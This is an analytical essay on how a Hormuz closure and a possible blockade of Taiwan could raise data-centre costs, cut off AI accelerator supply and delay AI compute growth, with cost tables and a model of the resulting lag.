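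Copper goes into nearly every cable and transformer. The Gulf affects copper production mainly by supplying sulphur for sulphuric acid. Mines use the acid to dissolve copper out of some ores, which yields about a fifth of the world's mined copper. Most of the rest goes through smelters, which sell acid and so gain when its price rises.

Gulf sulphur cost $436 a tonne more in the second quarter than a year earlier, based on the ICL prices given above. If a mine uses three tonnes of acid, made from about one tonne of sulphur, for each tonne of copper, its costs would rise by less than 5% of the copper's value at any copper price above $10,000 a tonne. That increase is serious for the mine but small for a buyer of transformers. But a mine that can't get acid would have to cut production, and Wallstreetcn reports that sulphur shipments through Hormuz stalled again in July. Tom's Hardware notes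 that copper was already scarce before the war because of demand from planned data centres.

Diesel prices affect the cost of every delivery to a building site, but not by much. A truck that travels 2,000 miles at 6.5 miles a gallon burns about 308 gallons. If diesel doubled from $4 to $8 a gallon, the trip would cost about $1,230 more, or 0.25% of the value of a $500,000 load.

Higher metal prices also affect transformer prices less than they once did. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that steel and copper used to drive transformer prices, but manufacturers' profit margins on power transformers had quadrupled as demand outgrew capacity. A manufacturer that already charges as much as buyers will pay may have to absorb part of a rise in metal prices.

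### Do many small cost increases add up?

The Asia Group argues that the main danger from disruption at Hormuz is the combined effect of many cost increases. Chipmakers can outbid others for helium, and a developer can afford more expensive aluminium, copper or diesel, but together these increases put pressure on an industry whose supply chains were already strained. The war has also raised inflation and made higher interest rates more likely, and companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres.

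A rough cost breakdown can test the claim about materials. Tom's Hardware puts electrical equipment at under 10% of a data centre's total cost, so the table uses 10%. The other shares are round assumptions for a site full of AI servers. The 1% increase for servers covers the tripled helium price and the doubling of TSMC's electricity price from the earlier examples. The increases for electrical and cooling equipment are based on the assumption that raw materials make up a third of the equipment's cost and that their prices rise by 30%.

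| Part of the site | Cost before | Increase | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $70 | 1% | $0.70 |
| Electrical equipment | $10 | 10% | $1.00 |
| Cooling equipment | $5 | 10% | $0.50 |
| Building and labour | $15 | 5% | $0.75 |
| Total | $100 | | $2.95 |

Together, the increases add about 3%, even though several of the assumptions are pessimistic. That alone would stop few projects when spare capacity is so scarce. Only 1.4% of space in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property company CBRE, summarised in Vincent (2026).

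The argument about interest rates is stronger. If a developer borrows the whole $100, each extra percentage point of interest adds $1 a year, so after three years it has added as much as all the increases in material prices combined. But the war is only one reason for higher rates. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect the enormous demand for money to build data centres to push rates up as well.

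A serious equipment shortage could cost a data centre more than all the small cost increases combined. Suppose the 100-megawatt site costs $4 billion, including its chips. A 3% increase would add $120 million, about as much as the site would lose in rent during a five-week delay. A shortage that delayed the site for longer would cost more. The Hormuz closure has not clearly caused such a shortage so far, so The Asia Group seems right that the small increases matter more in 2026.

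### Were half of America's 2026 data centres delayed or cancelled?

On 1 April, Bloomberg reported that nearly half of the American data centres planned for 2026 were likely to be delayed or cancelled because of shortages of electrical equipment. The Asia Group repeated the figure in its account of the Hormuz crisis, but the underlying estimate came out on 24 February, four days before the strait closed.

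In *Data center outlook*, written for the energy project tracker Sightline Climate, Wang (2026) counted at least 16 gigawatts of large data centres due to open in 2026, of which only 5 gigawatts were under construction. Since building usually takes 12 to 18 months, she thought 30% to 50% of the capacity might open late. Sightline Climate (2026) confirms that her estimate was worldwide. For the United States alone, Bloomberg used Sightline's figure of about 12 gigawatts, a third of it under construction.

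The word "cancelled" was mostly wrong, since Sightline had counted only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. Some delay is also normal. Goldman Sachs Research found that, historically, only about 72% of data centres due to open within a year did so on time. If 28% would have been late anyway, Sightline's range implies between 2 and 22 percentage points of additional delay.

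Even in the worst case, with half of the 16 gigawatts opening on time, the 8 gigawatts added would have exceeded the previous record of nearly 6, set in 2025 according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for the research company SemiAnalysis, argued in June that Sightline's count had missed much of the construction. According to their satellite data, the two largest cloud companies alone were building over 5 gigawatts. Over six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that the large cloud companies build themselves and less than 5% for sites they rent. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in criticising other forecasts. Both companies could be partly right, because SemiAnalysis had never expected the most speculative projects to open in 2026 and so had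 no need to change its forecast when they fell behind.

Later reports added little support for the claim that half were in trouble. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) described a July outlook from Currence, but the outlook gives the same totals as Sightline's February count, so it is probably not an independent estimate. In September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs expected only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online. In October, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 60 gigawatts under construction. Over 24 gigawatts of that, at just 40 sites, was at an advanced stage and due in 2027. The total for 2026 won't be known until next year.

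Most of the documented delays have causes on land. Oracle planned to run a site in New Mexico on gas turbines, but their estimated emissions came too close to a legal limit. It switched to fuel cells, but these also need gas, and the state had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the site to get its first power in 2029. Elsewhere they describe inexperienced developers, bad weather, local opposition and late suppliers. A contractor interviewed by Construction Dive named power, permits and labour as the usual reasons promising sites fail.

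Shipping can account for only a small part of the delays. Even if every data centre in the world received a crucial part two weeks late and had no time to spare, only those due to open in the last two weeks of the year would slip into 2027. If openings were spread evenly over the year, those would make up about 4% of its capacity, or 0.6 of Sightline's 16 gigawatts. The real share must be lower, because much of the equipment for American sites came overland or across the Pacific without any detour.

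## What would a closure of the seas around Taiwan cut off?

Closing the Taiwan Strait alone would delay most ships by about a day. A blockade of Taiwan that also stopped flights would cut off most of the world's new AI accelerators, because nearly all of them pass through a factory on the island. As of late 2026, these apparently still include the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Arizona.

### Sailing past Taiwan and sailing to it

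Almost half of the world's container ships and over a fifth of seaborne trade, worth $2.45 trillion, passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022, according to a February 2026 report by Bloomberg Economics. Much of this cargo travels between other countries and could go east of Taiwan. For a 30-day voyage, this detour would require only about 3% more ships to carry the same amount of cargo.

If the conflict spread, ships avoiding it would have to sail farther out into the Pacific. Bloomberg Economics expects that China's navy would also patrol the Bashi Channel, south of Taiwan, and the Miyako Strait, to the north-east. But Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities doubted that such a diversion would be an existential threat to many countries. She argued in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that it would therefore be hard to build a coalition against a blockade.

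Ships bound for Taiwan can't detour around a closure, because China can stop them near the ports whichever route they take. Taiwan's imports were worth 61% of its GDP in 2022, compared with 15% for China, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*.

### Why stopping flights matters

A purely naval blockade would gradually deprive Taiwan's fabs of fuel, but finished accelerators could still get out because they leave by air. If the blockade also covered aircraft, it would stop chip exports from the first day.

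China might manage this without threatening to shoot down planes. Bloomberg Economics suggests that it could require aircraft to disclose their cargo or to land in China for inspection first. Nvidia could hardly accept a landing in China for accelerators that US export controls keep out of the country. Airlines and insurers might also cancel flights on their own, as shipowners did with voyages through Hormuz.

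Chips need very little aircraft capacity. Suppose Taiwan exports ten million accelerators a year, each weighing 2 kg. Together they would weigh 20,000 tonnes, which freighters carrying 100 tonnes each could move in 200 flights, or about four a week.

Fuel is far too heavy to supply by air. In *Lights Out?*, a study of a possible blockade for the Washington think tank CSIS, Cancian (2025) calculated that an airlift to keep Taiwan's people alive would take about 39,000 tonnes of supplies and 860 flights a day. Taiwan normally imports around 60,000 tonnes of liquefied natural gas alone each day. The airlift would also need bases in Japan and would depend on China not interfering, and even then electricity production might fall to 20% of normal.

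The planes would fly home almost empty, so they could easily carry any finished chips, but the fabs would soon have no more to send. Mark Cancian, the study's lead author, told FlightGlobal that a massive airlift could supply "the very basics of life but the economy would collapse".

### How much of AI chip production is in Taiwan?

Published estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chips range from about 62% to over 90%, mostly because they cover different years and products. The highest well-known figure, 92%, comes from a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association.

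| What is counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in Taiwan for logic chips below 10 nanometres | 92% | 2019 |
| Capacity in Taiwan for the most advanced logic chips | 62% | 2024 |
| Capacity in Taiwan for less advanced chips | 31% | 2024 |
| TSMC's share of revenue from making chips for other companies | 70% | Published February 2026 |
| TSMC's share of advanced packaging for accelerators | Close to 90% | Published August 2026 |
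| Taiwanese companies' share of AI server assembly | Often given as about 90% | Mid-2020s |

The 62%, 31% and 70% figures are from Bloomberg Economics, and the packaging share is from Akimitsu. Logic chips process data rather than store it. The 62% figure understates Taiwan's share of accelerators because it includes capacity for phone and PC processors, which Samsung and Intel also make. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (August 2025) that Taiwan produced virtually all of the leading AI chips.

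Factories in Arizona have since taken over some of the wafer production, but an accelerator needs both a processor and packaging. Suppose factories outside Taiwan made 20% of the processors but did only 10% of the packaging. A blockade would then stop 90% of accelerator production, and the extra processors would go unused. Taiwan's share of packaging is therefore a better guide than its share of processors to how much the world would lose in the first months.

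The 90% figure for servers is less useful because it includes the many servers that Taiwanese companies build abroad. The share they assemble in Taiwan is unknown but must be smaller. Factories elsewhere could keep assembling servers until they ran out of accelerators.

### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

The table compares the effects of each action. Its durations and recovery times are rough judgements, since none of these actions has happened to a modern chip industry.

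| | Quarantine | Blockade | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming fuel and chemicals | Late, and some shippers stay away | Mostly stopped unless convoys get through | Stopped, with stocks at risk of attack |
| Outgoing chips | Continue by air unless China restricts flights | Stopped if the blockade covers aircraft | Stopped |
| Fabs | Intact, but may face power rationing | Intact, but probably idle within weeks or months | May suffer damage and lose staff |
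| Likely duration | Weeks or months, possibly repeated | Weeks to several months | Several months of fighting |
| Recovery | Days to weeks if the fabs kept running | About four to six months | Years if the fabs are damaged |

A quarantine could start with a single port or a few types of cargo. FDD (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that China would rather wear Taiwan down through friction than use force. According to Fox News, the methods the foundation expects include "routine" inspections, new customs rules and cyber intrusions.

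A quarantine could also stop far more trade than China officially restricts. In Cancian's opening scenario, the Chinese coast guard boards and seizes several ships, and commercial traffic to Taiwan then stops. LNG would be the most urgent loss because Taiwan stores so little of it.

China would probably avoid the word "blockade" even for a military operation, because a blockade is an act of war under international law and China regards Taiwan as part of its own territory. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at CSIS's launch event that China could call its actions a quarantine even if they were military. The name matters to other governments deciding how to respond, but it doesn't change how losing fuel supplies would affect a fab.

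After a blockade, finished chips could leave as soon as flights resumed. If fabs needed one or two months to restart and a new wafer then took three months to process, the first new wafers would be ready after four or five months and would still need packaging. The earlier power cuts each affected only a few plants, but if all of Taiwan's fabs had to restart at once, they would compete for the same engineers, spare parts and chemicals.

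An invasion could shut down fabs even if no missile hit them. Bloomberg Economics notes that China could cut their utilities with cyberattacks and that engineers might not want to work under siege. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that building a fab takes two to three years, and a country replacing several destroyed fabs at once would also have to wait for machines.

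China could wreck Taiwan's chip industry even if it failed to take the island. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* describes 24 war games of a Chinese invasion. Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the invasion in most of them, but Taiwan's economy was devastated.

### The CSIS blockade war games

Cancian and his colleagues ran 26 war games set in 2028. They fixed how far each side could escalate in 21 of them and let the players decide in the other five. China's options ranged from boarding ships with its coast guard to attacking US bases, and the other side's ranged from Taiwan defending only its own waters to US strikes on mainland China.

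Each turn covered a week. Players gave orders, then models estimated how many merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan and how much electricity the island could generate. Games with fixed escalation ran for up to 20 weeks and the free ones for about five.

The researchers also calculated that if nothing got through, gas would run out in about ten days. Coal would last seven weeks and oil 20, according to Cancian, or nine and 26, according to the presentation at CSIS's launch event. Electricity would fall to 20% of normal in week nine and 16% in week 26, by the presentation's figures. All manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops at 20%, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

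TSMC alone uses 8% to 9% of Taiwan's normal electricity, so at that point it would need almost half of what remained. Before the coal ran out, the government could keep the fabs running by cutting power to other users much more deeply, but it would have little reason to do so if the chips couldn't be shipped out.

The results depended heavily on how far each side escalated:

| China's action | Response | Result |
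|---|---|---|
| Coast guard and militia board ships | Taiwan's military attacks them | Taiwan could defeat the effort |
| Submarines and mines attack ships | Taiwan fights alone, with US munitions | China destroys 40% of inbound ships |
| Open attacks on ships offshore | US forces escort convoys | Electricity falls to 35%, then recovers fully within 20 weeks |
| Attacks on Taiwan's power grid and US bases | Wider war | Taiwan struggles to restore electricity, both sides lose heavily |

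A 40% loss rate would quickly use up a small fleet. If each ship faced that risk on every trip, about 22 out of 100 would be left after three trips (0.6³ = 0.216). Convoys with US escorts did much better in the third case, but Taiwan and the United States still lost over 100 merchant ships.

Ship ownership mattered greatly because the researchers assumed that ordinary shipping companies would sail only as far as Japan, where crews would move the cargo to ships controlled by Taiwan or the United States. Specialised LNG tankers were the hardest to find. Cancian therefore recommends reserving tankers in advance, as well as storing more fuel and protecting the power grid.

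Taiwan's preparations mattered too. With no imports, a better-prepared Taiwan still had 80% of its normal electricity in week eight, while a Taiwan that had replaced coal and nuclear power with gas and renewables had 20%.

The games assume that China has chosen a blockade, so they don't estimate how likely one is. They also assume that Taiwan resists and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. Two of the five free games escalated into a general war, which makes a long, stable blockade look less plausible, but five games played by a few teams can't give a reliable probability.

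In a 2024 CSIS survey, 89% of Taiwanese experts and 64% of American ones thought China was likely to use a blockade if it sought unification by force within five years. This doesn't mean they expected China to use force.

### What the Bloomberg estimates assume

Bloomberg Economics modelled five scenarios for Taiwan, including a US-China war and a full blockade. The table shows the change in GDP in the first year.

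| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |

The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. By the same ratio, the blockade would cost roughly $5.9 trillion. Bloomberg Economics considers both unlikely for now. It expects tensions to rise but stop short of a major crisis, and it estimates that this outcome would cost 0.2% of world GDP.

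Missing chips account for much of the blockade's total loss, which is 5.3% of world GDP. In the blockade, output falls by 60% in industries that use advanced chips, such as smartphones, and by 30% in those that use older ones, such as cars. Industries that use chips directly also happen to produce 5.3% of world GDP, so their own losses would be between 1.6% and 3.2% of world GDP. The rest of the loss comes from their suppliers, higher tariffs and falling markets.

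Veetil and Vemmarath's estimate is far lower, at 0.4%. It covers more sea passages but assumes Taiwan's chip exports are unaffected. The two models differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that losing those exports would do far more harm than rerouting ships.

Bloomberg's model assumes that a factory missing 30% of its chips makes 30% less. The factory could lose less output if it has spare chips or can use substitutes, and more if even one of the missing chips can't be replaced. If a war stopped all production in industries that use chips, the loss would exceed 15% of world GDP.

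The estimates also assume that each crisis lasts a year, although Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to end much sooner. If a blockade lasted three months and chip exports took another three to resume, the world would lose about half a year's supply. If the economic loss shrank in proportion, it might be around 2.7% of world GDP.

The estimate that a blockade would shrink Taiwan's own economy by 12.5% in a year looks too low, because CSIS calculates that Taiwan would have only a fifth of its normal electricity after nine weeks without imports. The 40% loss in the war is an assumption based on other modern conflicts, not a result of the model.

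In the war scenario, China also stops exporting chips, which removes 32% of the world's capacity for older types, and trade between China and the United States ends. Fighting disrupts ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. South Korea's GDP falls by 23%, more than twice the average fall worldwide. But the model may understate the financial damage, because share prices now depend so much on expectations about AI.

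### Must Arizona's chips still go to Taiwan?

In late 2026, Nvidia's most advanced chips from Arizona apparently still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Saleem (2026) reported on 27 July, in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, that the chips were being flown there. The two packaging projects that would make this trip unnecessary are scheduled to open in 2027 or later.

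According to I-Connect007, Nvidia's top Blackwell accelerators each contain two processor chips and eight stacks of HBM. In October 2025, all the TSMC plants that join these parts were in Taiwan.

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) describe the fabs' progress. The packaging dates come from I-Connect007 and TrendForce.

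| Arizona plant | Status or schedule |
|---|---|
| First TSMC fab | Making 4-nanometre chips and increasing output |
| Second TSMC fab | Equipment due in late 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third TSMC fab | Equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth TSMC fab | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth TSMC fab | Construction began on 4 December 2026, no public production date |
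| Amkor packaging plant | 2027 or 2028 |
| TSMC packaging plant | By 2029 |

Chen (2026) reported in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* that Amkor, an American chip-packaging company, had signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand packaging in Arizona.

Chips may still have to travel to Taiwan after Amkor's plant opens. TrendForce reports that TSMC's American plants will initially attach chips to the layer of fine wiring, and Amkor will mount the result on the package substrate. If Amkor does only the second step, the first will still have to be done in Taiwan until TSMC's own packaging plant opens.

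On 4 December, Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which would bring the total to $365 billion (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). The latest formal statements from TSMC and the US government still gave the total as $265 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion*). A fab takes two to three years to build, so the new money can add little capacity before 2029.

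### Samsung, Intel and South Korean memory

Samsung and Intel can also make and package advanced processors, but Nvidia can't simply send them a design made for TSMC. Stratechery says getting a chip to work on a new manufacturing process takes years. Chip designers have little reason to risk switching while TSMC is available, so its rivals get less business and build less capacity. Stratechery argues that the current chip shortage will do more than fear of war to make customers support a second supplier.

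A second chip supplier can reduce the losses from a disruption. Bloomberg Economics reports that smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80% in a war, but PC revenue by only 30% to 40%, partly because Intel could fill some of the gap. Nvidia's accelerators are more like smartphones in this respect. Samsung or Intel could help sooner with chips already designed for their manufacturing processes, if they had enough capacity.

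South Korean companies could probably keep making HBM during a blockade, because ships could reach South Korea by sailing around the closed waters. But most HBM goes to Taiwan, where it is packaged with processors. If Samsung and SK Hynix couldn't sell that HBM to another accelerator maker, they would have to store it or switch production to ordinary memory. Micron would also lose the memory it makes in Taiwan.

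Packaging plants outside Taiwan could try to combine Arizona's processors with South Korea's HBM. They would have to match TSMC's process, obtain suitable substrates and test the finished product, which would probably take many months. Until then, surplus processors and HBM would accumulate, and few new accelerators would be made. Accelerators already in data centres outside Taiwan would keep working.

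### Do the chips protect Taiwan or make it a target?

The argument that chips protect Taiwan, often called the "silicon shield", has two parts. China's factories need Taiwanese chips, so an attack would hurt China's own economy. Other countries also need the chips, so they have a reason to help defend the island. Bloomberg's blockade estimate supports the first part, since China would lose 8.9% of its GDP, compared with 3.2% for the United States.

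Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that competition over AI is weakening the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. US export controls have cut China off from many of the best chips made in Taiwan, so China has less to lose if production stops, while American AI companies still depend on those chips. If China's leaders feared that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, they could see an attack on Taiwan as a way to slow it down. They would also have a reason to act before chip plants in Arizona could replace Taiwan's, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think is unlikely before 2030.

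Taiwan is primarily a political issue for Beijing, so AI may not be China's main motive for moving against it. China also has reasons to wait, including a weak economy and doubts about its military's readiness, and its leaders may not believe that AI will soon give any country a decisive advantage.

Stratechery agrees that a large American lead in AI could make TSMC a target, and points out that China could destroy its fabs with missiles, without invading. It recommends keeping China dependent on Taiwan by selling it Nvidia chips and letting Chinese companies order from TSMC. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called selling advanced chips to China a big mistake with serious consequences for national security. Both positions carry a risk, because these sales would give China more to lose from an attack on Taiwan but would also increase its computing power.

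The two arguments largely concern different chips. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan for its phones, cars and machinery, and would lose that supply in a war. The argument that Taiwan is a target concerns accelerators that China mostly can't buy. Both could therefore be right, and the outcome would depend on how much economic damage China's leaders would accept to slow American AI.

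The historical evidence for the shield is weak. China had refrained from invading Taiwan for decades before TSMC became the leading chipmaker, so chips can't explain most of the peace. At CSIS's event, Swift argued more broadly that people often credit a policy with preventing a war without studying why the war didn't happen.

Moving production to Arizona should gradually weaken both arguments, because China would gain less by cutting off Taiwan's chips, but the United States would lose less by not defending the island. Neither effect can be large for accelerators in late 2026, because even chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan before they can be used.

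## How far could a shipping crisis delay AI development?

Losing 90% of new accelerators for a year would leave the world's AI computing capacity about ten months behind schedule. AI capabilities would probably fall behind by less, because much of their growth comes from better algorithms. The Hormuz crisis has had no visible effect that large, and sales of AI chips kept growing fast through 2026.

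### How fast the compute stock is growing

Accelerators already in data centres keep working when deliveries of new ones stop. A shipping crisis therefore slows the growth of the compute stock, the total capacity of installed accelerators, before it reduces the stock. Attacks on data centres can reduce the stock directly. Epoch AI reported that Iran struck Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf early in the war, though these weren't AI sites, and that the damage disrupted some of Amazon's services.

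The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. To add up different chips, Epoch AI measures how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second relative to an Nvidia H100. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

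The stock grew faster than this in 2025, when it tripled by Epoch AI's estimate, but its growth should slow towards that of sales. Suppose the stock rose from one unit to three in 2025, so chipmakers added two. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, or five units, the stock rises from three to eight, or 2.7-fold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a similar figure in November, with capacity up 2.6-fold in a year.

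These estimates count delivered chips, some of which have not been installed yet, so data centres could keep adding capacity for a while after deliveries stopped.

### How far behind would the stock fall?

Suppose the stock starts at 1 and normally grows at a steady rate *r*. After a time *T* it would be e^(rT), so the planned new supply is e^(rT) − 1. If a crisis removes a share *f* of that supply, the stock reaches only 1 + (1 − f)(e^(rT) − 1). Without the crisis, it would have reached that size sooner. The lag is the difference between the two dates:

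lag = T − ln[1 + (1 − f)(e^(rT) − 1)] / r

If the stock doubles every nine months, *r* is ln 2 ÷ 9, or 0.077 a month. In six months the stock would normally grow from 1 to 1.59. If 15% of the new chips are missing, it grows to only 1.50, which it would normally reach after 5.3 months. The delay is therefore 0.7 months, or about three weeks.

| Share of new chips lost | Lag after six months | Lag after a year | Longest possible lag |
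|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.7 months | 1.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 2.7 months | 4.7 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 5.3 months | 10.2 months | 30 months |

The last column shows what would happen if the loss never ended but the remaining supply kept growing as fast as planned. If half of all new chips were missing, the stock would eventually be half as large as planned, which would put it one doubling time behind schedule. A constant percentage loss therefore causes a limited delay, however long the loss lasts.

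The assumed growth rate makes little difference to the lag. If the stock tripled every year, as it did in 2025, losing 15% of new supply for six months would still cause a lag of 0.7 months, and losing 90% for a year would cause one of 10.0 months. But faster growth would leave the stock further below plan. After a year with a 90% loss, the stock would be 46% of its planned size if it normally doubled every nine months, and 40% if it normally tripled every year.

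A 15% helium shortage, like the one in the earlier estimate, would reduce chip production by less than 15%, because chipmakers can outbid most other helium users. Losing 90% of chip production for a year would take something more like a blockade of Taiwan lasting about seven months, followed by five months while the fabs restarted and processed new wafers.

The model does not account for chips wearing out or being retired. This matters little while the stock grows so fast, because most of it is new. With a nine-month doubling time, 84% is under two years old. If every chip lasted exactly five years, a year without any deliveries would reduce the stock by only about 1.5%, because chipmakers sold so few accelerators four to five years before that year. Owners would also have reason to keep old chips running if they couldn't buy new ones.

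### What happens when deliveries resume

The lag can shrink quickly if chipmakers return to their original production plans. After a year with a 90% loss, the world would be missing chips equal to 1.37 times the stock it had when the crisis began. This shortfall is more than half of the planned stock at that point, but only 9% of the planned stock two years later.

To return to those plans, chipmakers would have to keep building and equipping fabs during the crisis. If they can't, production restarts at its old level and then grows at the normal rate, as in the second row of the table. In the third row, existing fabs keep running throughout, but the industry adds no capacity for a year.

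| What happens during the year | Lag at the end | A year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of new chips lost, expansion continues | 10.2 months | 3.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 90% of new chips lost, expansion stops | 10.2 months | 11.2 months | 11.7 months |
| Output stays level, expansion stops | 3.5 months | 7.9 months | 10.2 months |

If chip factories stopped expanding for a year, AI development would eventually fall a full year behind, even if existing factories kept running at full output. Late deliveries of machines and construction materials could therefore do more lasting harm than a temporary shortage of gas or chemicals. Late deliveries to data centres could do similar harm, because chips can't be used until they have power. The lag would be shorter if expansion stopped for only part of the year, or if chipmakers caught up by building faster afterwards.

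### Better algorithms can make up for some missing chips

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training. He wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

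backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. But in the same discussion Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

Roughly 32,000 H100s could perform the 10^26 operations needed to train such a model in 90 days, assuming each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google's TPUs with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. A halt in deliveries wouldn't stop companies from training models of this size, though it could limit larger models, experiments and the number of customers they can serve.

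*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) compared models across many tests and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer would need only about a sixth as much computing power to match the previous year's results. The paper describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Researchers define effective compute as computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In a normal year it would grow about 15-fold (2.5 × 6). In a year with a 90% loss of new chips, computing power would grow by only 15%, so effective compute would grow about sevenfold (1.15 × 6). It would normally grow that much in eight and a half months. A ten-month lag in the compute stock would therefore delay effective compute by three and a half months, if algorithms kept improving at the usual rate.

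### Research also needs chips

Algorithms would probably improve more slowly in a chip shortage, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research compute were half of what a company had planned, progress would be 27% slower (0.5^0.45 = 0.73). In the 90% case, research compute would start the year at its planned level and end it at 46% of that, so progress would average 84% of the planned rate.

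The 0.45 figure may be too low if AI systems do much of the research, because those AI systems run on the same chips. If every part of the research slowed in proportion to the missing compute, algorithmic progress would average 69% of the planned rate. The table compares these cases for a year in which 90% of new chips are lost.

| Effect on algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain that year | Lag in effective compute |
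|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 times | 3.5 months |
| Follows the model used by Tadepalli | 4.5 times | 4.7 months |
| Slows in proportion to missing compute | 3.4 times | 5.9 months |

These lags would keep growing for a while after the crisis ended, because research would still have fewer chips than planned. The estimates are based on the assumption that training and research each lose the same share of their compute as the world does overall.

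Evidence from Anthropic leaves it unclear which row is closest. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

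Tadepalli argues that this leaves out part of the role of chips. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Taking that into account, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily. Lorica adds that the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the tests.

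Some algorithms also work best in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that raises efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If a shortage kept training runs small, developers would miss much of the benefit of such techniques. Davidson thinks the effect on overall progress is small, given how companies probably measure progress.

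*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal to slow AI deliberately, allows a rough comparison. It estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid self-accelerating progress, by about a year. The company in its example starts with 64% of its compute on this research, so the limit would cut its research compute by a factor of 4.3. If compute doubles every nine months, that cut equals 19 months of growth. If a lag in the compute stock had a proportional effect, a ten-month lag would delay the explosion by about six and a half months, slightly more than the delay in the last row of the table.

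Companies could protect research by taking chips from other work. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers. Moving half of that to research would increase research compute by 15% but reduce revenue. Companies could also rent more chips, since the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

Customers would probably notice a shortage before it slowed research much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, even without a loss of chip supply.

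### Would a long Hormuz closure derail the buildout?

On 10 April, Epoch AI judged that a long closure of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing. It rated the risk of disruption as low for Asian fabs and American data centres, medium for data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia, and medium to high for those in the Gulf.

American data centres were protected from the rise in gas prices because the country's LNG export terminals were already running at capacity. Foreign buyers couldn't quickly buy more American gas, so its price stayed steady while prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Even in those regions, existing data centres had little reason to shut down. An H100 uses roughly $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and can be rented out for over $15,000.

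Planned sites were more vulnerable. Epoch AI thought a 10–20% rise in total costs could lead developers to cancel some projects in Europe and Asia, though they might build in the United States instead. In the Gulf, Iran had threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site for OpenAI planned to start at over one gigawatt and eventually reach five. But Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres.

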